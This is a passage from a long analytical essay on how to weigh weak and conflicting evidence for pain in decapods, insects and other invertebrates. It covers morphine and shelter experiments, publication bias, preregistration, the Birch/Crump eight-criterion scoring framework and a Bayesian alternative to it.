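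The second result gives little reason to doubt the first, since crabs may be able to learn the easier task but not the harder one. It does narrow the conclusion, however. It is reasonable to say that when a safe alternative is within reach, shore crabs can learn to avoid a place where they were shocked, but less reasonable to say that they learn to avoid such places in general.

### Morphine in crabs

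In Woodruff's other example, the negative result weakened the evidence in a different way. In the 1980s, researchers found that morphine made mantis shrimps and one species of crab respond less to electric shocks. In the crab, naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, reversed the effect. This looked like pain relief, but a 1990 study found that morphine also weakened the crab's response to a moving shadow, which presumably does not hurt.

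In a 2011 experiment, Barr and Elwood tried to distinguish pain relief from general unresponsiveness. They injected shore crabs with either morphine or a control liquid and gave each crab 20 opportunities to leave a brightly lit area for a dark shelter, where some crabs received a shock. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* explains that if morphine relieved pain, crabs given it should have been less reluctant to enter a shelter where they got shocks. Instead, they entered less often, even when there was no shock. According to *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research*, the morphine group seemed limp and unresponsive for the first ten trials but behaved like the other crabs in the last ten.

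This experiment could hardly have detected pain relief. In the early trials, the crabs could barely walk, and by the later ones the drug had probably worn off. Its negative result is therefore weak evidence about whether morphine relieves pain in crabs. But the experiment greatly weakened the earlier positive results, because it showed that morphine could stop a crab reacting to a shock without relieving any pain. The naloxone result adds little support for pain relief, since a drug that blocks opioids would probably reverse their sedative effects too.

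So Woodruff is wrong to treat the third species as an exception to a pattern found in two others. As Elwood says, the crabs in all these studies became less responsive, and only the interpretation changed. But this also weakens the case of anyone who counted the early studies as evidence of pain, because the indicator was absent from those studies even if their p-values were sound.

A second experiment was better able to detect pain relief. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* (2024), Barr and Elwood injected 96 crabs with morphine or water, then injected one hind leg of each with water or one of three strengths of acetic acid. None of the 24 crabs given water in the leg rubbed it, held it up or cast it off. Of the 72 given acid, 25 rubbed the leg, 24 held it up and 42 cast it off. Morphine made no clear difference. Twelve crabs given morphine and twelve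 not given it held up the leg, and 19 given morphine cast it off, compared with 23 not given it.

Each drug group included 36 crabs with acid in the leg. If morphine halved the number that cast off the leg, a comparison of that size would have about a 79 per cent chance of detecting it. If morphine halved the number that held the leg up, the chance would be only about 37 per cent. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that morphine does not greatly reduce casting off the leg, the more extreme response, and weaker evidence about holding it up.

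Elwood argues that none of this counts against crabs feeling pain, because their bodies may control it without opioids. But in his 2025 review, *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, he accepts that the negative findings "might lessen the case for pain" if all animals that feel pain use opioids to regulate it. He also writes that if morphine had worked, researchers would certainly have claimed it as support. If success would have been evidence for pain, failure must be some evidence against it, though Elwood does not draw this conclusion. That evidence may be weak, because a sentient crab could fail the test in many ways.

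### Morphine in honeybees

The honeybee study had a much larger sample, but its negative result is just as hard to interpret. Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, ran two experiments with 540 bees each. In one, they attached a pinching clip to a hind leg of half the bees. In the other, they cut off the end of a middle leg. The bees lived five to a cage for four days and could drink from two feeders, one with plain sugar solution and the other with sugar solution containing morphine. If the injuries hurt and the bees could learn that morphine helped, the injured bees should have drunk proportionally more from the morphine feeder.

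The injured bees did not take a larger share of their drink from the morphine solution than uninjured bees did. The share was about 30 per cent in all groups. The clip did not significantly change how much of either solution the bees drank. The amputated bees drank more in total than uninjured ones, 0.75 grams compared with 0.65 (p = 0.026), and Groening and colleagues suggest that they needed extra energy for an immune response.

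The amputated bees also drank significantly more of the morphine solution, 0.25 grams compared with 0.20 (p = 0.011). If the researchers had measured only the morphine feeder, they could have reported that injured bees give themselves a painkiller. Birch's rule would then have had the significant result it requires, for one of the most highly regarded indicators. Measurements from the other feeder showed that this interpretation was probably wrong.

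Elwood offers three explanations for the negative result. The bees may not have felt pain, morphine may not have relieved it, or the bees may not have connected the relief with the right feeder because they could drink from both before the drug took effect. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (2023) adds that insects lack the opioid receptors that detect morphine. Groening and colleagues had cited experiments in which morphine weakened bees' stinging response to shocks, and they said the drug might act on other receptors. But given the crab studies, a weaker response to shocks is not good evidence of pain relief.

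Testing more bees would not solve these problems, because if morphine cannot relieve a bee's pain, that bee will fail the test however large the sample. A study can therefore have high power to detect a change in drinking and still be unlikely to detect pain.

Later insect studies have used indicators that don't depend on a drug. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024) reports that bumblebees protect themselves after a harmful stimulus, and that this behavior requires the brain. This raised the number of criteria met by bees and their relatives from four to five on one published list of eight. The morphine experiment had not lowered that number, because a failed test and an untried test both add nothing to it. *Honeybee Sentience*, a 2025 review of the case for protecting bees in European law, is more cautious, classing wound-grooming and similar responses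 to injury as protective reflexes that do not conclusively show pain.

### Old experiments, newly published

Missing studies can distort the record in either direction. In 2008, Barr, Elwood and colleagues reported that glass prawns groomed an antenna after the researchers brushed it with acid or caustic soda, and did so less after a local anaesthetic. Puri and Faulkes ran similar tests on two species of shrimp and one of crayfish, and found no such grooming (*Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, 2010). They also recorded from nerves in the crayfish's antennae and found no cells that reliably responded to caustic soda or hydrochloric acid.

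In his review, Elwood attributes this failure partly to low power, because Puri and Faulkes had only 17 to 24 animals in each analysis, while the original study had 144. He also criticises their statistical tests and their use of hydrochloric acid instead of acetic acid. The difference in results is more likely to come from the species, the part of the body or the method than from low power, which matters less when an effect is large. In a similar experiment from Elwood's own laboratory, 28 of 36 prawns flicked their tails as soon as caustic soda touched an eyestalk, and none of the 36 touched with seawater did. If Puri and Faulkes's animals had reacted like that, even 12 with caustic soda and 12 without would almost always have given a significant result. *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* (2024) has since reported nerve responses to acetic acid in shore crabs, so the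 failure in crayfish does not hold for all decapods and all acids.

Elwood's laboratory ran the eyestalk experiment in the winter of 2006–07 but did not publish it until 2024. In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain*, Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2024) argue for scepticism about pain in fish and aquatic invertebrates and object, among other things, that nobody had replicated the 2008 prawn study. Barr and Elwood (2024) say this criticism prompted them to publish *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*. They found that prawns picked at the eyestalk treated with caustic soda and did so less after the anaesthetic, although the anaesthetic also seemed to irritate the prawns.

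The same experiment changed how an earlier result was interpreted. Puri and Faulkes had found that one of their three species took longer to start moving after contact with caustic soda, but dismissed this as a false positive because the other two species did not show it. Barr and Elwood found the same delay in glass prawns and concluded it was real. Neither interpretation was unreasonable given the evidence available at the time.

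In 2024, the same laboratory published two more experiments, both carried out in 2008. One was the acid and morphine study. The other, Barr and Elwood's *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (2024), tested 60 shore crabs with shocks of 0, 6 or 12 volts in a dark shelter and bright or dim light outside it. The crabs were more willing to enter the shelter when the light was bright and the shock weak.

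Most of what these three papers added supports the case for pain, so the unpublished results were not all negative. A regulator reviewing the evidence in 2017 would have underestimated that case on some points and missed a second negative result about morphine. But publishing old experiments after critics ask for them is no substitute for publishing everything at the time, because readers cannot tell how many other experiments from those years remain unpublished or whether their results support pain.

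### How selection imitates convergence

Suppose that research teams run 20 independent tests for signs of pain in an animal that shows none. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If a team with a significant result publishes it and the other teams do not publish theirs, the animal satisfies Birch's rule.

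The same 20 tests will give about four results with p-values below 0.20. A typical set would be 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, which Fisher's method combines into a p-value of 0.013, almost as low as the 0.011 for five snail studies that each had p = 0.10. If only these four results are published, they will seem to converge on pain even though all four arose by chance.

Publishing only the results that point one way can turn a mixed record, Rachael Brown's third pattern, into her first. If 20 teams each test ten snails that choose at random, about seven or eight teams will find more than half their snails choosing the safe chamber, about as many will find the opposite, and the rest will find a tie. If only the first group publishes, the regulator sees seven or eight studies that all agree. A regulator who doesn't know about the unpublished results would calculate the chance of seven studies agreeing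 in this way by luck as 1 in 128.

A few missing studies can undo an apparent convergence. Adding four unpublished studies with p = 0.5 to the five with p = 0.10 raises the combined p-value from 0.011 to 0.054. Missing results can have this effect even if they lean neither for nor against pain.

Rachael Brown's proposal is therefore vulnerable to selective publication, but so is Birch's rule. In 20 tests of an animal with no real effects, the chance of getting at least five p-values below 0.20 is 37 per cent, while the chance of getting at least one below 0.05 is 64 per cent. On this measure, Birch's rule is more likely to give a false alarm. However, it is easier to fix, because a regulator can ask for a repeat of the one significant experiment. If each of the 20 tests had to succeed twice, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 64 to about 5 per cent. A stricter limit of 0.005 would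 reduce it to about 10 per cent without a repeat.

### Magnesium for heart attacks

Pooling small studies led to the right conclusion about streptokinase. Egger and Davey Smith used magnesium, another treatment for heart attacks, to warn that meta-analysis can mislead. In 1991, researchers pooled seven small trials of intravenous magnesium with about 1,300 patients. Of those who received magnesium, 3.8 per cent died, compared with 8.2 per cent of the others (p < 0.001). A larger trial, LIMIT-2, then followed more than 2,300 patients and found about a quarter fewer deaths with magnesium.

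In 1995, the ISIS-4 trial reported on 58,050 patients. Within five weeks, 7.6 per cent of those who received magnesium had died, compared with 7.2 per cent of those who did not receive it. Egger and Davey Smith thought selective publication was a likely reason for the discrepancy between this result and those of earlier small trials, since small trials with disappointing results are easy to abandon or leave unpublished.

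Defenders of magnesium replied that many ISIS-4 patients had received it too late. This objection was reasonable, much like Elwood's that a harder learning task is not a fair test of pain. But a later trial of about 6,200 patients, which gave magnesium early, also found no benefit. Researchers could also test Elwood's explanation by giving crabs both versions of the shelter task in one experiment and keeping everything else the same.

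The pooled p-value for magnesium was lower than any combined value in the snail examples, and nothing about it indicated a problem. Most researchers on animal sentience have no prospect of a trial the size of ISIS-4, which had 58,000 patients, to reveal whether selection has shaped the evidence about a little-studied snail. They therefore have to guard against selection earlier, by knowing which studies people began.

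### Stegenga on evidence that disagrees

Even a complete record of results may not give a clear answer. In 2009, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued that people who praise agreement between different kinds of evidence tend to overlook how often such evidence disagrees. One of his examples was research on how influenza spreads, where different methods supported different routes of transmission. When the evidence conflicts, the rule that agreement strengthens a hypothesis gives no guidance, and researchers have no generally accepted method for weighing and combining the different kinds.

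This applies to decapods. The trade-offs in hermit crabs and the first shelter experiment support the claim that decapods feel pain. The second shelter experiment supports it only in part, and the morphine experiments do not support it. A writer could present the record as convergent by leaving out the morphine experiments as irrelevant to crustaceans and the second shelter experiment as too difficult, or as mixed by counting every experiment equally. Rachael Brown's three patterns do not show which description is right.

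In principle, likelihood ratios can resolve Stegenga's difficulty, because they weight each result separately and don't require the results to agree. But the difficulty returns when researchers disagree over what the ratios should be. Elwood would give the failed morphine tests a ratio close to 1, and Woodruff would presumably give them a lower one.

Elwood's explanations of the negative results are each plausible, and some have independent support. But he offers them after seeing the results. If defenders can always find a reason why a failed test was unsuitable, sentient and non-sentient animals will have equally favourable records. Sceptics can make the same mistake by finding a reflex or a simple form of learning behind every success. To guard against both, researchers could state before each experiment how much a success would raise their confidence in sentience and how much a failure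 would lower it.

### Registering studies in advance

Surveys suggest that selective publication is a problem in research on animal minds. In 2021, Benjamin Farrar and colleagues published a survey of 210 animal cognition researchers, who said that they had published most of their own studies, but that negative or inconclusive results were often the reason when they had not. Seventy-three per cent thought that parts of the field could face a replication crisis if people carried out more replications. The survey collected opinions rather than counting unpublished studies, and animal cognition covers much more than sentience.

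Farrar and colleagues later examined how published articles describe non-significant results. They found that 84 per cent of titles and 64 per cent of abstracts that reported such results presented them as showing no effect. So some published negative results probably look stronger than they are, while others are never published. These errors bias the evidence in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

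Preregistration helps with both. Researchers publicly record their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect data, so readers can check for later changes and see that a study existed even if its results never appear. For the honeybees, a registered plan could have specified that the test was morphine's share of what the bees drank, not the amount. With a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

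Neither method needs extra animals, so both suit the species that concern Rachael Brown. If the five snail teams had all published registered reports, and a search of the register found no others, the regulator would know that the five positive results were the whole record. Missing results would then not distort the combined p-value of 0.011. Without the register, the same five results might be the only ones published out of twenty. A lawmaker who wanted to admit weak convergent evidence could require registration, though this would exclude nearly all existing studies and every anecdote.

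Studies run across several laboratories also address the problem of small samples. In the ManyPrimates project, for example, zoos and research centres give the same test to the primates they house and combine the results. Shore crabs are common enough for several laboratories to repeat the shelter and morphine experiments on a large scale. This would make the field less reliant on Elwood's group, although laboratories that follow the same protocol can all share its flaws. Large studies would be harder with a rare snail that lives in only one place. Neither a register nor more laboratories can fix a test that a sentient animal would fail.

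## Frameworks that score several indicators

In 2017, Birch objected that a rule admitting weak evidence would give lawmakers no clear way to decide how much was enough. He and four colleagues later published a scoring framework that combines several kinds of evidence, after the UK government asked them to assess cephalopods and decapods. Their *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) presented the same framework to other scientists, along with the results for decapods.

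Under this framework, an animal needs several indicators for a favourable verdict, and experts judge all the evidence for each indicator instead of looking for one significant result. This resembles the open method of combining evidence that Rachael Brown's proposal lacked. But her proposal concerns indicators that no one has firmly established, so it matters how the framework treats an indicator supported by only fairly good evidence.

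### The eight criteria

Birch and colleagues started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991. The European panel that recommended protecting decapods in 2005 had used the same list. Birch and colleagues thought some of the criteria were too narrow. One required opioid receptors, although an animal might regulate pain with other chemicals. They thought others were too easy to meet. An animal that resists a repeat of a harmful procedure may simply have become more sensitive to it, and even jellyfish, which have no central nervous system, can become sensitised.

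Elizabeth Irvine analysed the overlaps in the new list. The list's first four criteria concern the nervous system: nociceptors (the nerve cells that detect harm), integrative brain regions, links between the two, and responses to painkilling chemicals. The other four concern behaviour and set more specific requirements than the old list did.

Criterion 5 requires the animal to trade off threats against rewards flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares them on a common scale. Criterion 6 requires it to tend, guard or rub a wound in a way that probably involves representing the wound's location on its body. Criterion 7 requires it to associate harm with a neutral stimulus or learn new ways to avoid harm. An injured animal meets criterion 8 if it learns to give itself a painkiller, learns to prefer a place where one is available, or puts getting one ahead of other needs such as food.

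Crump and colleagues merged some indicators that an earlier list had counted separately, such as self-administering a painkiller and giving something up to obtain one. They also left out physiological stress. Shore crabs that received electric shocks had higher levels of lactate, a sign of stress, than unshocked crabs that behaved similarly. But stress is not necessary for pain, and it can occur without pain.

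As a check on the list, they note that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria and that sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. This shows that the criteria separate two easy cases, but not how often a non-sentient animal with a more complex nervous system would meet them.

### From confidence levels to a verdict

For each criterion, the assessors state how confident they are that the animals meet it. "Very high" means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means they are convinced although some room remains. They use "medium" when concerns about the reliability of the evidence prevent high confidence. "Low" means there is little evidence either way, and "very low" or "no confidence" means the evidence is seriously inadequate or missing, so a low rating does not mean the animals probably fail the criterion.

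These confidence ratings apply only to the detection step. In the attribution step that follows, assessors count the criteria met with high or very high confidence. Dawkins thought that Crump and colleagues had defined high confidence both as evidence that an animal meets a criterion and as evidence of sentience itself. They replied that confidence levels describe only the evidence for a criterion.

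| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Protection is clearly merited |
| 5–6 | Strong | Regard the animals as sentient in welfare law |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Protection may be reasonable, for example if close relatives have stronger evidence |
| 2 | Some | Do not rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | "Unknown" if the other criteria are uncertain, "unlikely" if good research shows them to be absent |

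None of these verdicts is tied to a stated probability. "Strong evidence" means enough evidence for lawmakers to treat the animals as sentient, and evidence can meet that standard even if the animals probably feel nothing.

### Cephalopods and decapods

Birch and colleagues gave separate ratings to four groups of cephalopods and six of decapods. The last column below shows the result of applying their scheme to those ratings.

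| Animals | High or very high ratings | Medium ratings | Verdict from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | 1 | Very strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | 2 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | 1 | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| True crabs | 5 | 0 | Strong |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | 3 | 1 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | 1 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | 1 | Some |
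| Caridean shrimps | 2 | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | 1 | Unknown |

All the remaining ratings are low or very low, and the assessors were never confident that a group fails a criterion. They attributed most of the differences to how much researchers have studied each group. Octopuses and true crabs have been studied often, while hardly anyone has looked for sentience in nautiluses or penaeid shrimps. Birch and colleagues therefore recommended that UK welfare law treat every cephalopod and decapod as sentient, including the groups with only one high rating. Parliament later did so in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act.

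In their overall findings, the assessors describe the evidence for caridean shrimps as substantial, but their ratings support only two criteria with high confidence, which counts as "some evidence" under the scheme. They also gave the shrimps two medium-confidence ratings, which may have influenced the description even though the scheme does not count them.

Birch's treatment of hermit crabs shows how much his standard had changed. In 2017, he used their trade-offs between avoiding shocks and keeping their shells as his model of good evidence, and considered them enough to justify protecting every decapod. In 2021, he and his colleagues had only medium confidence that hermit crabs and their relatives meet the criterion for trade-offs, so it adds nothing to the group's score. The group's three points come from nociceptors, integrative brain regions and flexible self-protection.

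### Insects

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the framework to six orders of insects, assessing adults and juveniles separately. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites, which amounts to strong evidence of pain. Adults of the other orders except beetles met three or four, and so did some juveniles. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but there were large gaps in the research, especially on juveniles.

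Some of the behavioural evidence on insects resembles the work on crabs. According to *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, bumblebees put up with unpleasant heat to reach sugar water. They made similar choices when only cues they had learned to associate with the heat and sugar were present, so a reflex to heat cannot explain the behaviour. Injured tobacco hornworm caterpillars appear to tend the exact site of a wound. The evidence from painkillers is harder to interpret because they also affect how insects move and learn. The article gives more weight to evidence from drugs that reduce anxiety in vertebrates, one of which makes fruit flies avoid light less.

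On this count, flies score higher than true crabs and twice as high as hermit crabs. This does not mean that a fly is more likely to be sentient than a crab, because fruit flies are among the most intensively studied animals in biology and researchers have had more opportunities to establish each indicator in them. Scores can be compared across animals only if researchers have looked equally hard for the indicators in each, and the framework does not correct for differences in research effort.

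AWRN's *INSECT SENTIENCE*, a summary of the same review, reports high or very high confidence in most cases where there was evidence to evaluate. For adult insects, then, the main problem is missing research, and how medium ratings are treated probably matters less than it does for shrimps.

### Eight medium ratings

Suppose researchers have studied an animal for all eight criteria, and the results suggest that it meets every one, but small samples or imperfect controls prevent high confidence. The animal scores zero, and the scheme classes its sentience as "simply unknown", the same as for an animal no one has studied. A second animal might have nociceptors and integrative brain regions, both established with high confidence, and no other evidence. It scores two, for "some evidence of sentience", although many animals without feelings could probably have both features.

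The framework therefore combines several well-supported indicators but gives no weight to the pattern Rachael Brown described. The sea snail, with five results of seven out of ten animals each, would at best receive five medium ratings and again score nothing.

Birch and colleagues leave some room for judgement. They call the scheme a rule of thumb and write that "extra caution may be warranted" when many indicators are uncertain rather than shown to be absent. A panel could cite this to recommend protecting the animal with eight medium ratings, but the framework does not specify how many medium ratings would justify departing from the count. Birch had objected to the same vagueness in proposals to admit weak evidence.

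Assessors can also rely on weak evidence earlier, when they rate a single criterion. When Crump and colleagues assessed decapods, no one had conclusively demonstrated nociceptors in them. Puri and Faulkes had found none that responded to extreme acidity or alkalinity in crayfish antennae. They later recorded a response to hot water, but it might have come from ordinary heat sensors. However, crabs and lobsters express genes related to those that nociceptors use in other animals, and their close relatives, the insects, have nociceptors. Crump and colleagues concluded from these findings and from behavioural evidence that confidence in decapod nociceptors should be high. Nautiluses received the same rating on evolutionary grounds, although no one had looked for nociceptors in them.

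These inferences are reasonable, and they take the form that Rachael Brown defended, in which several inconclusive lines of evidence together support a conclusion that none could support alone. The assessors allow this within a criterion but not across criteria. They also made no formal calculation, so another panel could rate the same studies "medium". The ratings are published with reasons, which makes the process more transparent than an unexplained verdict, but the line between medium and high is a matter of judgement, unlike a fixed threshold such as a p-value of 0.05.

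### Proposals to weight the criteria

Giving partial credit for weaker evidence would be a simple remedy. Several commentators proposed a related change, giving some criteria more weight than others. Culum Brown (2022), in *Fine-tuning the criteria for inferring sentience*, suggested a weighting for each criterion, and Jablonka and Ginsburg also wanted numerical weights. Crump and colleagues agreed that the criteria are unequal. They consider nociceptors weak evidence and a preference for painkillers compelling on its own, but each adds one point to the score.

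Crump and colleagues still rejected numerical weights, because researchers disagree about which criteria matter most. Some of their commentators favoured the organisation of the nervous system, others flexible behaviour, learning or a preference for painkillers. Even people who ranked the criteria in the same order would have to decide how much more one should count than another, and Crump and colleagues think too little is known to settle this.

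However, a framework still weights its criteria when nobody chooses the weights. A simple count gives every criterion a weight of one, and a cut-off at high confidence gives every medium rating a weight of zero. Because the criteria overlap, some also count more than once, so an animal gets three points for meeting criterion 3.

A panel could try several sets of weights to see how much the choice matters. If a medium rating earned half a point, caridean shrimps would rise from two points to three and have substantial evidence, which is how Birch and colleagues already described them. Cuttlefish would rise from four to five and join true crabs in the "strong" category. Verdicts on the other groups would stay the same. The animal with eight medium ratings would score four (substantial evidence), or two (some evidence) if each rating earned a quarter of a point. The exact credit is arbitrary,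 but either score describes that animal better than zero does.

Culum Brown also suggested a separate category for insufficient data, to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that an animal lacks the trait. Crump and colleagues replied that assessors can already express confidence that an animal fails a criterion, but that they had not yet found such a case. They acknowledged that this might be partly because negative results are hard to publish. In the review of insects, they began marking untested criteria "no research found". This makes the ratings clearer but doesn't change the count, because failing a criterion still subtracts nothing from it.

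In *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, Veit (2022) suggests that sentience may come in degrees and that the confidence ratings could be reinterpreted that way. Penaeid shrimps, now rated at medium confidence, might then have "quasi-sentience", and the law could give different levels of protection to different degrees of sentience. Sentience may well come in degrees, but these ratings are not evidence that it does. Penaeid shrimps score poorly because hardly anyone has studied them, and a good new experiment could raise their score even if their sentience stayed the same.

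In a separate commentary, Veit proposed a ninth criterion, the complexity of an animal's life history, measured by the number of variables and constraints in the evolutionary problem the animal faces. Crump and colleagues answered that it is unclear how anyone would count these. Unlike their eight criteria, Veit's does not correspond to an established kind of experiment.

### Birds around 1969

The scheme's most important threshold is five indicators, the point at which lawmakers should regard animals as sentient. Birch and colleagues gave little argument for this number. Defenders of the framework have since offered a historical argument, based on what scientists knew about birds when the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act in 1970. The amendment broadened the Act from a handful of species to warm-blooded animals in general, including birds, though not those used in research or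 farming.

By 1969, researchers had identified integrative regions in the brains of birds and had found that birds respond to painkillers and learn to avoid harm. Most of this work was on pigeons. The evidence for nociceptors was mixed, and physiologists did not publish the first recordings of likely nociceptors until 1970. No one had tested birds for motivational trade-offs, flexible self-protection or a preference for painkillers when injured. If an assessor had applied the framework to all birds together, birds would have met three criteria with high or very high confidence, and the evidence for another two would have been weaker.

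Two orders of insects now meet six criteria, and insects as a class meet seven. Defenders of a five-criterion threshold argue that if legislators were right to protect birds on the evidence available in 1969, that threshold cannot be too low today. They claim only that meeting five criteria is good enough evidence for precaution, not that it proves sentience or makes it more likely than not.

One objection is that birds were more likely to be sentient to begin with, so legislators needed less evidence. The defenders answer that this was less obvious in 1969, when behaviourism still strongly influenced psychology and many people thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. But this reply concerns what people believed then, and someone who praises the decision today may be relying on what researchers have learned about birds since.

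Bayes' rule shows how much the objection matters. Suppose that each established criterion has a likelihood ratio of 2 and that the criteria are independent. Meeting three criteria would raise a bird's probability of sentience from 50 to 89 per cent, but an insect's from 5 to only 30 per cent, so evidence that justified a given treatment for the bird would not by itself justify it for the insect. Meeting six would raise the insect's probability from 5 to 77 per cent, or from 1 to 39 per cent. The comparison therefore holds fairly well despite the objection, but only if the six criteria are close to independent.

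Comparing whole classes is less convincing because a class can meet seven criteria even if no single species in it does. For example, flies might meet some of the criteria and cockroaches the others. In 2017, Birch refused to generalise across a class for a similar reason.

The historical argument also doesn't favour a threshold of five in particular. If three well-supported criteria were enough for birds, the same reasoning would support a threshold of three. The argument also doesn't show that legislators were responding to the scientific evidence. They may have included birds because most people already assumed birds could suffer, or because leaving farms and laboratories out of the change kept its costs low.

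### Refinements against false positives

The same defenders want to reduce the framework's false positives, the cases in which it leads people to treat a non-sentient animal as sentient. Unconscious or partly disconnected nervous systems can meet some of the criteria. Unconscious humans have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and the links between them, and they respond to painkillers, so they meet four criteria, which would count as substantial evidence. However, sentience is a capacity, and most unconscious people still have it. Rats and cats whose higher brain regions have been disconnected are better examples. Such rats can protect a wound flexibly, and such cats can learn simple associations. These results show that individual criteria are fallible, but they come from different animals, so they do not show that a single non-sentient system would meet five criteria.

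The first proposed refinement is to let evidence that a trait is absent count against an animal. So far this would change little for insects, because the only relevant result comes from a poor test in which injured honeybees did not prefer morphine.

The second change is to weight both the criteria and the quality of the evidence. A preference for painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the available points and robust evidence all of them. The defenders concede that the exact figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but think they would still be useful because people could see where they disagree and test whether the disagreement affects the decision. The change is meant to reduce false positives, but it would also count weak indicators toward the score for the first time.

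The third refinement would use evolutionary history to decide how far to generalise a result. At present, a finding in a few species is treated as applying to their whole order. Most of the data for the order that includes bees, wasps and ants come from fairly large social species, but most species in the order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. Some traits also change quickly within a group. In one subfamily of bees, complex social life evolved three times and disappeared up to twelve times, so finding it in a few species is weak evidence about the others.

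Evolutionary history can also fill gaps in the evidence. No one has tested fleas or scorpionflies for nociceptors, and the framework would give them a very low rating. But they are the closest relatives of flies, and every insect that researchers have examined has at least some of the genes involved in nociception. An assessor could reasonably count this as weak evidence that fleas have nociceptors too, which would be better than treating them as a complete unknown.

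The defenders expect that such refinements might change which precautions are appropriate for insects, but probably not whether any are. They have not recalculated the scores to test this. Their prediction is plausible mainly because the precautions they count include voluntary moral restraint, such as a researcher taking more care with insects in the laboratory, which requires less justification than a law. A lower score could still leave insects outside welfare legislation.

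### A Bayesian version of the scheme

A panel that wanted to weight each indicator by its strength could use a Bayesian model instead of counting the criteria an animal meets. The panel would need a starting probability that the animal is sentient. For each criterion, it would also need a Bayes factor measuring how strongly the data support the claim that the animal meets it, and estimates of how many sentient and non-sentient species meet it.

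As before, suppose that 80 per cent of sentient species and 40 per cent of non-sentient ones meet each criterion. Suppose also that a high or very high rating corresponds to a Bayes factor of 20 and a medium rating to a Bayes factor of 3. The likelihood ratio for sentience from one high rating is then

(0.8 × 20 + 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 20 + 0.6) ≈ 1.9

and the ratio from one medium rating is

(0.8 × 3 + 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6) ≈ 1.4

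A medium rating is thus only slightly weaker evidence than a high one, because uncertainty at the attribution step limits both. An untested criterion has a ratio of 1. With these invented figures and independent criteria, the model gives the following probabilities of sentience.

| Evidence | Verdict from the count | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two high ratings | Some | 3% | 16% | 47% |
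| Three high ratings | Substantial | 6% | 26% | 63% |
| Five high ratings | Strong | 19% | 56% | 86% |
| Eight medium ratings | Unknown | 16% | 50% | 83% |

The animal with eight medium ratings scores zero in the count, but it is almost as likely to be sentient as one with strong evidence. This result depends on the Bayes factor assigned to a medium rating. If it is only 1.5, eight medium ratings raise the probability of sentience from 5 to 15 per cent, about the same as two high ratings, which is still an increase that the count leaves out.

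The starting probability makes a larger difference than most of the steps in the scheme. An animal that starts at 20 per cent and gets three high ratings ends up more likely to be sentient than one that starts at 5 per cent and gets five. The count has no starting probability, so people can use it without agreeing on one. For the same reason, two animals with the same verdict may have very different probabilities of being sentient.

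A shared cause would matter even more. Suppose again that one non-sentient species in ten has machinery that produces every indicator without feeling. If the starting probability of sentience is 5 per cent, every row of the table then gives a probability between 13 and 16 per cent. Eight medium ratings are as strong evidence as two high ones, and five high ratings are hardly stronger. The distinctions between "some", "substantial" and "strong" evidence therefore depend on the criteria being reasonably independent, as Rachael Brown's argument does.

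The Bayesian model can also take account of failures. With the original figures and independent criteria, five high ratings and three untested criteria give a probability of 56 per cent. If good research had shown that the animal definitely fails the other three, the probability would be about 4 per cent, slightly below the starting probability. The count gives "strong evidence" in both cases. The drop is so large because the figures are based on the assumption that most sentient species meet each criterion. If many sentient species fail a criterion, as seems likely for a preference for painkillers, failing it lowers the probability much less.

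Such a model would meet Birch's demand for a transparent standard in one respect, since a panel could publish every input and fix the required probability before anyone did the research. It would not meet his demand for a standard that opposing sides can accept, because no one knows how often non-sentient species meet each criterion. Crump and colleagues' objection to weights is stronger here, because the model needs many more numbers than a weighted count. The panel could give ranges instead of single figures and report which verdicts hold across them. For the animal with eight medium ratings, "unknown" would hold across the ranges only if medium ratings carried almost no information.

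## The charge that the inference is unscientific

Even if a panel published every number in its Bayesian model, some critics would still call the conclusion unscientific. Rachael Brown expected this and answered the charge in her commentary, but she did not name anyone who makes it or spell out what it means. Critics of research on animal sentience have made at least four different complaints:

- Admitting weak evidence lowers scientific standards. Diggles and colleagues, for example, want lawmakers to keep the bar high.
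- Researchers who care about animals select their evidence and interpret it to fit. Browman and Skiftesvik (2011), in *Welfare of aquatic organisms*, see this in much of the literature on aquatic animals.
- Nobody can check independently whether an animal is sentient, so nobody can find out how reliable an indicator is. Behaviourists, who hold that psychology should study only observable behaviour, have long argued along these lines.
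- Moral stakes should not influence standards of evidence. Marian Dawkins comes close to this when she asks researchers to keep the science of sentience apart from the politics of welfare.

A good answer to one of these may do nothing to answer the others.

### Lower scientific standards

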